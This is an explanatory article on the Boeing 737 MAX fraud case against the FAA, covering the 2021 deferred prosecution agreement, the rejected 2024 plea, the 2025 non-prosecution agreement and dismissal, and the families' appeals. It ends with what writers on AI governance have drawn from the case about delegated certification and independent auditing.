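# Boeing's 737 MAX fraud case and what it shows about holding AI companies to account

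## What did Boeing hide from its regulator, and what did the 2021 agreement require?

*United States v. The Boeing Company* was a federal criminal case about flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes in less than five months. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation safety regulator, and agreed the same day to suspend the prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion in payments. Boeing admitted the facts, but no court convicted it. Prosecutors found in 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement and later made two further deals with the company, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. People who work on AI governance are interested in the case because prosecutors used criminal law against a company for misleading the agency that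 oversaw its technology.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after takeoff on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on March 10, 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. Fortune's *Boeing pleads guilty to fraud in fatal 737 Max crashes* (2024) reports that airlines could not fly the plane again until Boeing made MCAS less powerful and changed it to use signals from two sensors instead of one. MCAS was fixed control software that followed rules its engineers had written, not AI.

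### The software and the training decision

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient airliner. The new plane had larger engines, and because of their size and position, the nose tended to pitch up in a high-speed corkscrew maneuver called a wind-up turn. Normal passenger flights don't involve such turns, but the FAA could have refused to certify the plane if Boeing hadn't fixed the problem. Boeing's fix was MCAS, which adjusted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down without any input from the pilot. In the original design, MCAS could act only in that turn, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8.

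Two FAA groups with different reporting lines made separate decisions about the plane. One judged whether it was airworthy. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG), decided how much extra training a pilot who already flew the older 737 would need. The AEG graded this "differences training" from Level A, the lightest, to Level E. It published its decision in a report, where it also told Boeing which systems the pilots' manuals had to cover.

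The important distinction for Boeing was between Level B and Level D pilot training. Pilots could complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet, anywhere in the world. Level D generally required a session in a full-flight simulator, which cost millions of dollars, and took pilots away from passenger flights. Airlines that already owned 737s therefore had a good reason to choose the MAX over a competitor's plane, as long as the AEG required no more than Level B. Boeing made staying within Level B one of its stated design objectives. In November 2014, one of its technical pilots wrote to another, "[N]othing can jepordize level b."

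### What Boeing admitted

The fullest account of the deception is the Statement of Facts attached to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). Boeing accepted it as true and promised not to dispute it in any later prosecution. It describes two employees without naming them. They were Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot, and a colleague who later took over that job. Their team was supposed to give the AEG everything relevant to the training decision. The account below is Boeing's admission about the two pilots. A jury acquitted Forkner in 2022, and no court has found the account proved against either man.

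In June 2015 Forkner and others briefed the AEG that MCAS could act only in the high-speed turn. Boeing then changed the design so that MCAS could act from about Mach 0.2, which covered nearly the plane's whole speed range, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing. The AEG did not know about the change when it provisionally settled on Level B in August 2016. Forkner emailed colleagues that the program's managers were "VERY happy", and added that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane".

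On November 15, 2016, Forkner was flying a simulator when he saw what he took to be MCAS working at low speed. He messaged his colleague that the system was "running rampant in the sim on me" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, since nobody had told them. That was fair at the time, but Forkner then asked a senior engineer, who confirmed that MCAS could act outside the high-speed turn.

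Boeing admitted that from this point the two men knowingly left the AEG with a false belief. When Forkner's contact at the AEG asked how the simulator session had gone, Forkner did not mention the change. Two days after the session, the AEG sent a draft of its report, and Forkner proposed deleting a mention of MCAS, writing, "We agreed not to reference MCAS since it's outside normal operating envelope." He repeated the request in January 2017. The AEG had agreed earlier to leave MCAS out because it believed pilots would never encounter it in ordinary flying. This was no longer true, and the two men did not tell the AEG.

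The AEG's July 2017 report specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS, and neither did the pilots' manuals. After the Lion Air crash, the second pilot told the AEG that he had not known about MCAS's wider range. He also caused Boeing to give the agency a presentation that described the removal of MCAS from the report as a joint decision and did not mention the 2016 messages.

According to an admission in the same document, other Boeing employees did disclose the wider range to the FAA, but only to the staff who judged airworthiness. The office that set pilot training also needed the information and did not have it. The case is therefore evidence that Boeing deceived the people who set pilot training, but not that it hid the redesign from the whole agency. It also does not address the separate question of delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's own staff carry out safety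 approvals on the FAA's behalf.

### The crime, and how two pilots made it Boeing's

Prosecutors filed a single count under section 371 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to conspire "to defraud the United States, or any agency thereof". "Defraud" has an unusually wide meaning here and doesn't require anyone to lose money. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual* (2020), the Supreme Court held in 1924 that it covers obstructing a lawful function of government by "deceit, craft, or trickery, or at least by means that are dishonest".

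The elements are short. In the Ninth Circuit's *Conspiracy to Defraud the United States*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, prosecutors must prove three things:

- two or more people agreed to obstruct an agency's lawful work by deceitful or dishonest means
- the defendant joined knowing of that aim and intending to help achieve it
- at least one member did something to carry the plan out, which need not itself be illegal

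The crime is the agreement to deceive, whether or not the deception works. Obstruction alone is not enough, nor is being wrong or unhelpful. For the third element, the Justice Department's two-page charging document, the *Criminal Information* (2021), listed two emails: Forkner's January 2017 request to delete MCAS, and one from July 2017 that sent the finished report to airlines.

A company can commit this crime through quite junior employees. American law attributes an employee's acts to the company when the employee acts within the scope of the job and intends, at least in part, to benefit the company. Boeing admitted that its two pilots met both conditions. Prosecutors did not have to show that any executive knew, and they did not need an outside conspirator because a company can conspire with its own employees. The rule on employees' acts made the charge easy to bring, but it also kept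 the charge narrow, since a case built on two technical pilots shows little about who else at Boeing was to blame.

### Three ways to settle a corporate case

Prosecutors who do not want a trial can seek a guilty plea, a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) or a non-prosecution agreement (NPA). With a guilty plea, the company is convicted and a judge has real power over the outcome. In the type of plea that prosecutors usually choose for large companies, the two sides agree on a sentence and the judge accepts or rejects the deal.

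Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but postpone pursuing it. Boeing's term was three years. If Boeing kept its promises, the Justice Department would ask the court to dismiss the charge permanently six months after the term ended. If Boeing broke them, the department could prosecute, using the company's own admissions as evidence. The department would decide "in its sole discretion" whether Boeing had broken them. The judge has little to do at the start beyond stopping the speedy-trial clock. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2023 that the trial judge could not rewrite Boeing's agreement, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The judge has a larger role at the end, because prosecutors need the court's permission to dismiss a filed charge.

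A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) normally involves no criminal charge, so no judge is involved. Otherwise, NPAs and deferred prosecution agreements often impose similar requirements on a company, according to *Look Before You Leap*, a paper on environmental prosecutions. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors that both occupy "an important middle ground" between dropping a case and winning a conviction.

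### Where the $2.5 billion went

The headline figure gives a poor idea of the punishment. Boeing agreed to pay $2,513.6 million, in three parts:

| Payment | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines for the grounding | $1,770 million | 70% |
| Compensation to the families of those killed | $500 million | 20% |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | 10% |

The penalty was slightly under a tenth of the total. Boeing could count money it had already paid to airlines toward the largest item. The families' fund came to about $1.4 million for each person killed, and taking the money did not stop a family from suing.

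Prosecutors based the criminal penalty on what Boeing had saved. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a company's base fine can equal its gain from the offense, and Boeing's own estimate of what simulator training for the MAX would have cost was $243.6 million. A "culpability score" then sets the multiplier. Boeing started with five points, got two more for its size and for the involvement of someone with substantial authority, and lost two for cooperating and accepting responsibility. The final score of five meant a fine of one to two times the gain, or $243.6 million to $487.2 million. The agreement set the penalty at the bottom of that range, equal to the estimated saving.

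The families' figure for the maximum fine, $24.78 billion, was about fifty times as large. In *Follow-Up from the Victims' Families on a Fine and Related Issues*, their lawyer, Paul Cassell (2024), pointed out that the guidelines let a court use gain in place of loss only when it cannot reasonably work out the loss, which he thought was easy enough to estimate. He valued each life at the Transportation Department's standard figure, which gives about $3.6 billion for 346 people, and added $8.76 billion for airlines. That made $12.39 billion, and federal law allows a fine of up to twice the loss. Even using gain alone, Cassell calculated a maximum of about $6 billion, twice the $3.0 billion he estimated as Boeing's net profit from the offense.

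The two sides disagreed mainly about causation. Cassell could cite the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, who found in 2022 that the 346 people would not have died without Boeing's conspiracy. Prosecutors replied in the Justice Department's *Government's Consolidated Response in Support of the Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) that O'Connor had been deciding whether the families counted as crime victims. For that, they wrote, he needed only to find causation more likely than not, on expert evidence that a jury might never have heard. But the Supreme Court held in 2012 that a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact that raises the maximum fine. Prosecutors said that after some 200 interviews and 15 million documents, they could not prove to that standard that the fraud caused the crashes or the grounding, or that the gain or loss exceeded $243.6 million. Without proof of any gain or loss, the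 maximum fine would have been $500,000.

The government had the stronger legal argument about proof. A jury would have had to find beyond reasonable doubt that crews who knew about MCAS, or had trained for it, would have saved their planes, which is plausible but hard to prove. The result is still awkward, because the largest payment in the agreement compensated airlines for a grounding that prosecutors would not say the crime had caused, and the 346 deaths had no effect on the size of the penalty.

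The Justice Department also did not bring a heavier charge over the deaths. In a November 2024 letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, it explained that federal manslaughter law applies only within a special American jurisdiction, and neither plane had crashed inside it.

### Why prosecutors were lenient

Prosecutors held several things against Boeing. It had not voluntarily reported the offense. Its response "frustrated" the investigation for the first six months, and prosecutors gave it only partial credit for cooperating after that. It also had a 1989 conviction, a 2006 non-prosecution agreement and a 2015 civil settlement with the FAA. In its favor, it had replaced top managers, set up a safety committee on its board, and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the business units.

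Prosecutors decided against an independent compliance monitor, an outsider who would have checked Boeing's conduct and reported to the government. Boeing would instead report on its own compliance program at least every three months. The main reason seems to have been that prosecutors thought the wrongdoing was narrow. They wrote that the misconduct was not pervasive, did not involve many employees and was not "facilitated by senior management". They also relied on the fact that other employees had told other FAA staff about the redesign. Boeing's public statement, carried by Inside Defense, likewise described an agreement "based on the conduct of two former Boeing employees".

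In a statement in Clifford Law Offices' *Boeing Hit With $2.5 Billion Criminal Penalty*, a firm that represents victims' relatives called the deal a "Boeing Protection Agreement" and the penalty "a rounding error". The firm complained that the wrongdoers would escape and that the documents would stay secret. The first complaint goes too far, because the agreement did not protect any individual from prosecution. The objection to leaving the families out was sound, and the Justice Department later apologized for not consulting them.

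The finding about senior management is harder to assess because no trial tested it. Four months earlier, a congressional investigation had reached a broader conclusion, blaming Boeing's managers for not being open and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight", according to IndustryWeek's *737 MAX*. Cassell also quoted a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that some prosecutors had wanted to look into whether executives misled investors about the plane's safety, but that supervisors told them to concentrate on Forkner.

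### The trial of Mark Forkner

Forkner was the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged. In October 2021, a grand jury indicted him on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four counts of wire fraud, meaning fraud by electronic communication. O'Connor dismissed the aircraft-parts counts before trial because MCAS did not meet the legal definition of an aircraft "part", although Boeing had conceded in its own agreement that it did.

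The trial opened in Fort Worth in March 2022 and lasted less than four days. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a *Seattle Times* report, gives the fullest account. Everyone accepted that Boeing had widened MCAS's range, but the jury had to decide whether Forkner knew. David Loffing, a senior engineer, testified that he had confirmed the change to Forkner when Forkner phoned him after the simulator session. Stacey Klein, Forkner's counterpart at the FAA, testified that Forkner "lied" and never passed this on.

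The defense called one witness, a Boeing test pilot, who said that Forkner had seen a glitch in the simulator and reported it as one. Forkner's lawyers added that no email, text or memo recorded the call to Loffing, and that Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's team a document with the old MCAS description. By their account, Forkner learned of the change to MCAS only after the Lion Air crash. The jury acquitted him on all four remaining counts in under two hours.

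Forkner's lawyers also presented him as a mid-level employee made a scapegoat for a failure by Boeing and its regulator. Many people outside the defense team agreed. Flying reported that one juror spoke of a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". The Volkov Law Group's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal* faulted prosecutors for pursuing him while senior officers and directors escaped prosecution. Richard Reed, a former FAA safety engineer, told the *Seattle Times* that Forkner was "certainly not innocent", though he too thought the jury was right. The trial never explored the pressure from management to keep training cheap, or how MCAS was approved despite its flaws.

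The acquittal did not legally clear Boeing. Unlike conspiracy to defraud an agency, wire fraud requires a scheme to take money or property. But both charges require an intent to deceive, and the evidence of that intent came from the same few people and messages. Prosecutors admitted to O'Connor in August 2024 that a trial of Boeing would be, "in all material respects, a repeat of the prior trial".

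## Why did the case end without a conviction?

On January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) came off a 737 MAX during Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, two days before Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement was due to end. Prosecutors then had six months to decide whether Boeing had kept its promises. On May 14 they told Judge O'Connor that it had not, which meant Boeing could face trial on the original charge. Eighteen months later, O'Connor dismissed the charge at the prosecutors' request, although he thought some of their main reasons were poor.

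### How Boeing broke the 2021 agreement

In 2021 Boeing promised to run a compliance program that would prevent and detect fraud "throughout its operations". Prosecutors later decided that the program did not reach far enough into Boeing's factories, though they did not accuse the company of deceiving the Aircraft Evaluation Group again. They set out their reasoning in an attachment to the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Before Boeing delivers a 737 MAX to an American customer, an employee certifies to the FAA that the plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly. That employee relies on the factory's build records, so bad records can lead Boeing to make a false statement to the FAA.

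One problem was "out-of-sequence" work, in which employees fix or finish a job after its planned stage. In assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing identified a risk that this would lead it to deliver unairworthy planes, but senior executives prioritized keeping planes moving through the factory. The compliance department took no part in those assessments. Boeing also received many reports that employees had broken its rules on recording the removal of parts. Without a record, Boeing could not verify that anyone had put a part back properly.

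The third problem was "stamping", the step in which mechanics and inspectors confirm they have done a job as required. Boeing received hundreds of internal reports about it. In April 2024 the company disclosed that employees at its 787 factory in South Carolina had stamped unfinished work as complete. Prosecutors said those employees did not understand the stamping policy and had not had effective training in it.

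This finding concerned weak controls and the risk of fraud, not a second conspiracy. Prosecutors gave Boeing credit for the changes most closely related to the original crime, which were new procedures for formal communication with regulators and mandatory training on being open with them.

Prosecutors did not mention the door plug blowout in their account of the breach. But Cassell, the families' lawyer, wrote in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that the blowout exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations under the agreement.

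Boeing did not concede that it had breached the 2021 agreement. It agreed only that the account of the breach represented the prosecutors' views, and O'Connor later said that the company "hints that it may have legitimate arguments" against the finding. Those arguments had little legal value, because the agreement let prosecutors alone decide whether Boeing had breached it.

### The guilty plea that O'Connor rejected

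In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original conspiracy charge. The Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) set the fine at $487.2 million, twice Boeing's estimated gain, and credited Boeing with the $243.6 million it had paid in 2021. Boeing would serve three years of probation and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Per year, that was about 75% more than it had planned to spend on its compliance program in 2024. O'Connor would decide how much restitution, if any, Boeing owed the families.

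Boeing would also have to accept an independent compliance monitor, which prosecutors had not required in 2021. They now wrote that Boeing had not fully implemented or tested its anti-fraud program. Prosecutors would advertise for candidates, choose one with feedback from Boeing, and give O'Connor ten days to raise concerns. The monitor would send prosecutors a confidential report each year and file a public summary in court.

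O'Connor rejected the plea on December 5, 2024, in the *Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. He had broad discretion, since a judge can refuse this kind of plea for being too lenient or against the public interest. Both of his reasons concerned the monitor.

The first was a sentence committing prosecutors to choose the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion". They assured O'Connor that they would choose entirely on merit, and that "diversity" included considering people who weren't former Justice Department officials. He didn't accept this, because they had said their definition of diversity was "generally consistent" with a 2021 executive order that expressly included race. He was also concerned that Boeing, which could strike one of six candidates, would take race into account. Boeing had published targets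 for Black representation in its workforce, and removed them from its website after he asked for briefs on the subject.

O'Connor's second reason for rejecting the plea was that it sidelined the court. Prosecutors would select the monitor and receive the reports, and the plea did not let O'Connor require Boeing to follow the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations as a condition of probation. Prosecutors replied that they had a "proven track record of effective oversight" and would enforce the recommendations themselves, which would spare the probation office the work. O'Connor pointed out that they had already overseen Boeing for three years. If Boeing had broken the agreement during that time, he wrote, it was fair to say that their attempt had failed.

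The second objection, over who would make Boeing follow the monitor's advice, was much stronger than the first because a period of self-reporting had already failed. The diversity sentence had no real connection to Boeing's fraud, and the parties could have deleted it. But neither objection ruled out a conviction. O'Connor did not reject the charge or the fine. The two sides could have returned with a plea that gave him more control over the monitor, but they chose a deal that needed much less from him.

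### The 2025 non-prosecution agreement

Prosecutors and Boeing agreed on the outline of a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) on May 12, 2025, and signed the final version on May 29. Boeing admitted again that its employees' conduct was a crime. In return, prosecutors promised to ask Judge O'Connor to dismiss the charge and not to prosecute Boeing for that conduct unless it broke the new agreement. The NPA did not protect any individual from prosecution.

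The Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025) put the value of the deal at "over $1.1 billion". The total works only if it leaves out the penalty that Boeing had paid in 2021:

| Part of the 2025 deal | New money | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty ($487.2 million, less $243.6 million already paid) | $243.6 million | US Treasury |
| Second fund for the families | $444.5 million | Estates of the 346 people killed |
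| Compliance, quality and safety | $455 million | Boeing's own programs |
| Total | $1,143.1 million | |

Only about a fifth of the total was a new criminal penalty. The largest part was money Boeing would spend on itself, and it could count spending since July 2024, ten months before the signing. The families' fund came to about $1.28 million for each person killed. Prosecutors set the amount with help from financial experts, using information families had sent in about their economic losses. Families who took the money could still sue.

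The biggest change from the plea was in oversight. A compliance consultant, whom Boeing proposes and the Justice Department approves, replaced the monitor. The consultant can have no current financial interest in Boeing and cannot work for it for two years after the agreement ends. The consultant must meet prosecutors at least every three months, send them at least two reports, and tell them directly about any apparent crime. But the reports are confidential, and Boeing makes the final decision on every recommendation, though it must give prosecutors its reasons for refusing any. The consultant also has no authority to review Boeing's engineering or manufacturing decisions.

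Prosecutors argued that they no longer needed a monitor because Boeing had improved its compliance program since the plea and the FAA had placed full-time inspectors at each of Boeing's major factories after the Alaska Airlines blowout. This argument was reasonable for manufacturing safety but less convincing for fraud. The original crime was possible because Boeing's employees knew something that the FAA's training staff did not.

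The NPA runs for two years from its signing or from the date Boeing hired the consultant, whichever came later. Prosecutors can end it early or extend it by up to a year. If they decide that Boeing has broken the agreement, they have until a year after the term ends to refile the old charge, even if the normal deadline for bringing it has passed.

| | 2021 deferred prosecution | 2024 plea (rejected) | 2025 non-prosecution |
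|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Boeing admitted the facts, without a conviction | Guilty plea and conviction | Boeing admitted the facts and the crime, without a conviction |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $487.2 million in total | $487.2 million in total |
| Oversight | Boeing reported on itself | Monitor chosen by prosecutors | Consultant proposed by Boeing |
| Judge's power | Could not rewrite the terms | Could reject the whole deal | Had to approve the dismissal, with little room to refuse |

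### The families' views

The victims' families disagreed about the non-prosecution agreement (NPA). Prosecutors reported that relatives of more than 110 victims, or their lawyers, supported it, supported settling before trial, or did not oppose it. A lawyer for the families of 49 victims conveyed the "reluctant approval" of 47 of them, who valued finality, certainty and some further compensation. One relative wrote that "the grief resurfaces every time this case is discussed". Other families wanted a trial and opposed any settlement.

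Those who objected told O'Connor that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction, that the fine was not really the maximum, and that nobody independent would watch the company. The families also argued that prosecutors had tried to "short-circuit" his review by signing a binding promise not to prosecute before asking him to dismiss the case.

### Why O'Connor dismissed a charge he thought should go ahead

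O'Connor granted the dismissal on November 6, 2025, in the same district court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), but much of the ruling criticizes the NPA. Prosecutors had told him that the agreement held Boeing accountable, brought immediate benefits and avoided an uncertain trial. He agreed with the families that the NPA "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep passengers safe. He summarized the government's position with some sarcasm: Boeing had committed a crime, failed to reform on its own, then needed an independent monitor, and would now reform with the help of a consultant it had picked.

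O'Connor called the prosecutors' claim that they might lose at trial "unserious". The prosecutors had a confession, signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer, that covered every element of the crime. They had cited Forkner's acquittal, but O'Connor thought the cases were different. Forkner had argued that he was a scapegoat and blamed Boeing's corporate culture, and O'Connor believed the charge against Boeing was aimed at that same culture.

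He was right about the confession, which would have been very hard for Boeing to overcome. His explanation of the Forkner verdict is weaker. The charge against Boeing still depended on the intent of Forkner and his colleague, which a jury could have doubted again. But Boeing, unlike Forkner, had signed a confession, so the risk of an acquittal seems a poor reason to give up the case.

O'Connor could not refuse a dismissal simply because the reasons for it were poor. Rule 48(a) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets prosecutors drop a charge only with "leave of court", and a judge may refuse when dismissal is "clearly contrary to manifest public interest". The families took this to mean that O'Connor could judge the public interest for himself. But the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Texas, had interpreted the phrase much more narrowly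 in older cases.

Under those cases, a judge must presume that prosecutors are acting in good faith. To overcome this presumption, the families needed evidence that prosecutors had betrayed the public interest, for example by taking a bribe or dropping a case because they disliked the victim or wanted to attend a social event. Prosecutors also had to justify their decision with more than a bare conclusion, but the judge could not replace their assessment with his own. O'Connor relied especially on a 1975 case, *United States v. Cowan*, in which the Fifth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had refused to let prosecutors drop serious charges in exchange for a guilty plea in another case with a lower penalty. O'Connor thought his disagreement with prosecutors was of the same kind. He found no bad faith and found that prosecutors had consulted the families properly this time.

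Even if Judge O'Connor had denied the motion to dismiss, there might not have been a trial, because the non-prosecution agreement still bound prosecutors to their promise not to prosecute. The charge would have remained pending with no prosecutor willing to try it. His power to reject the earlier plea deal had mattered because Boeing could not be convicted and sentenced on the agreed terms without his approval. A year later, the parties had a deal that would take effect whatever he decided.

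### The families' appeals

The families' other route was the Crime Victims' Rights Act (CVRA), a 2004 federal law that gives victims the right to confer with prosecutors, to receive timely notice of plea deals and deferred prosecution agreements, and to be treated fairly. Prosecutors failed to follow it in 2021. In February 2020, during the Boeing investigation, a Justice Department official had told a representative of the families that there was no criminal investigation, and the families had no chance to comment before the department filed the first agreement. O'Connor later found that prosecutors had broken the law through a legal error, not bad faith, because they wrongly believed that the dead did not count as victims of the fraud. But he concluded that he had no power to provide a remedy.

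The families asked the Fifth Circuit to overrule the trial judge and remove Boeing's protection from prosecution. Judge Stephen Higginson (2023), in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, wrote for the court that judges could not rewrite deferred prosecution agreements, and that removing Boeing's protection while keeping its obligations would be unfair to the company. But because prosecutors had filed a charge, he wrote, the trial judge had to protect the families' rights at every stage until the case ended. The court therefore rejected the challenge as "premature" but left the families free to try again. Higginson also urged Congress to set clear rules for judicial review of these agreements.

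Higginson expected the case to go to trial or end in a guilty plea if Boeing broke the agreement, and expected prosecutors to ask for a dismissal if Boeing kept it. Prosecutors found that Boeing had broken it but asked for a dismissal anyway, an outcome Higginson did not discuss.

Thirty-one families returned to the Fifth Circuit after O'Connor's dismissal, and it heard their case on February 5, 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A different panel of judges ruled against them on March 31. The court held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released prosecutors from it, leaving no binding contract to set aside (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The NPA reused the old penalty calculation, but the judges thought the families should have contested that calculation by challenging the NPA itself.

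The court also found no violation of the CVRA in 2025. Prosecutors had held a video call with the families about two weeks before signing the NPA and explained that it would require the government to seek a dismissal. The families said that prosecutors had misled them about whether the charge could be refiled, since the deadline for bringing it had passed. The judges disagreed because the charge was still pending when Boeing signed, so it had not expired on the date that mattered under the NPA. The court held that it had no jurisdiction to decide whether O'Connor should have allowed the dismissal, because the CVRA lets victims appeal over their own rights but not over the merits of dropping a prosecution.

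Cassell called the result "a cruel judicial bait-and-switch", because the court told the families in 2023 that they were too early and in 2026, in effect, that they were too late. The criticism is fair. Each ruling makes sense separately, but together they made the families wait until the case ended, and by then Boeing's own breach had wiped out their complaint. Judge Edith Brown Clement had seen a similar danger in 2023. She wrote separately that O'Connor could have set the agreement aside earlier, because otherwise prosecutors and companies would have a reason to negotiate in secret and hope for a dismissal years later.

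Cassell's complaint about the non-prosecution agreement is less persuasive. He wrote that this was the first time in more than 70 years of Rule 48(a) that prosecutors had made a binding promise not to prosecute before moving to dismiss, and that the court had not questioned this. But the judges cited two cases in which prosecutors had made their promise first. One is a weak comparison because prosecutors had never filed federal charges, but the other did involve a promise to dismiss.

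In April the families asked the full Fifth Circuit to hear the case, arguing that the ruling let corporate defendants exploit a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court asked the government to respond, then refused on May 22 to rehear the case. It issued an amended opinion that still held it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The ruling took effect on June 18. As of its July 24 update, the Justice Department's case page listed no petition to the Supreme Court. On September 1, a law firm for some of the families announced that payments from the second fund were starting (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

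### Civil claims

Civil litigation against Boeing continued after the criminal case ended. A federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. That is more than ten times the roughly $2.7 million per victim that the two Justice Department funds together provide. Norwegian Air subsidiaries are also suing Boeing, alleging that it overstated the 737 MAX's safety when it sold them the planes. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that they have asked a judge to order a former executive to testify about what Boeing's leaders knew during the plane's development. The suit could produce evidence about senior management that the criminal case did not.

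## What lessons have writers on AI governance drawn from the case?

Writers on AI governance usually cite the 737 MAX as a failure of safety regulation and rarely cite the fraud case. Two of the works discussed here appeared in 2020, before prosecutors charged Boeing. Three later ones mention the criminal case only briefly, to show that penalties exist or that companies cut corners. The difference matters because the crashes and the prosecution exposed separate faults. Congressional investigators blamed the FAA for handing too much of its work to Boeing, but the fraud charge concerned a decision that the FAA had kept for itself and that its staff made based on false information.

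### Delegated certification at Boeing

The FAA has let manufacturers' employees carry out some of its safety approvals for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created a broader program, Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company runs a unit of employees who act for the agency. They inspect and test parts of a design and decide whether those parts meet the rules. The FAA reviews their work, concentrating on the riskier items, and issues the certificate. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the program was meant for well-understood, low-risk designs, so that the FAA could stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

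MCAS was safety-critical, but Boeing did not classify it that way. Doing so would have drawn more scrutiny from the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler's coverage of the House report. Fortune (2019), citing one unnamed person, reported that Boeing employees working under the FAA's delegation program had certified at least part of the suspect software.

The House investigators found several cases in which these employees did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". The FAA denied that Boeing had approved its own plane, telling Insurance Journal (2019) that it had "never allowed companies to police themselves" and that Canadian and European regulators delegate in similar ways. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans did not endorse it.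 Their senior member, Sam Graves, said the investigation had started from the conclusion that the system was broken, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

### The case for independent regulators and auditors

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield used the crashes to argue for a different kind of outsourcing. They proposed that governments set the safety results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete for its business.

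They thought the Boeing case showed how strongly governments are tempted to hand regulation to industry, even where lives are at stake. They proposed handing it to someone other than the company being regulated. They imagined aircraft manufacturers spinning out a safety startup, overseen by the FAA, with the goal of guaranteeing that new planes were safe and that typical pilots could learn to fly them within a day. Such a firm would have had reason to look for faults in MCAS and to check that pilots could handle it, without a Boeing manager telling its staff to hurry.

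Clark and Hadfield also saw the FAA as a warning for their own plan, since private regulators need supervision too. A 2015 government audit found that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing certification work, had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. The paper's other warning came from credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave high ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. A safety startup that depended on Boeing's fees could face the same temptation, especially over pilot training, because Boeing wanted to sell a short course.

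Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues made a similar argument six years later in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They want independent experts to check frontier AI developers' safety claims using confidential information from inside the companies. They conclude from the 737 MAX that "self-certification and delegation of audits create dangerous conflicts of interest". They also warn that an auditor without enough technical knowledge of its own can end up approving claims without properly checking them.

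They write that Boeing "self-certified 96% of the parts for the 737 MAX" and cite the House report, but the figure is wrong, or at least misplaced. For the MAX, that report counts delegated certification tasks rather than parts, and the highest share it gives is 87%. The 96% figure probably comes from The New York Times' *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis* (2019), also published in the Bend Bulletin as *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing’s 737 Max crisis*. In that article, an FAA official said that by 2018 the agency was letting Boeing certify 96% of its own work. That figure covers the whole company in the year after the MAX entered service.

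| Share | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (28 of 87) | MAX certification tasks delegated to Boeing in 2013 | House Transportation Committee |
| 87% (79 of 91) | MAX certification tasks delegated by November 2016 | House Transportation Committee |
| About 94% | Certification work that four US manufacturers approved on their own aircraft in 2018 | House Transportation Committee |
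| 96% | Boeing's own work that it certified by 2018 | The New York Times |

The correction only slightly weakens the argument about conflicts of interest, since 87% is still most of the work, and the rise from 32% during the project is arguably more troubling than either total. The fraud case poses a larger problem for the argument because it involved no delegation. The Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG), which Boeing's pilots misled, consisted of FAA employees with no stake in Boeing's sales. An independent auditor who relied on the same pilots could have made the same mistake.

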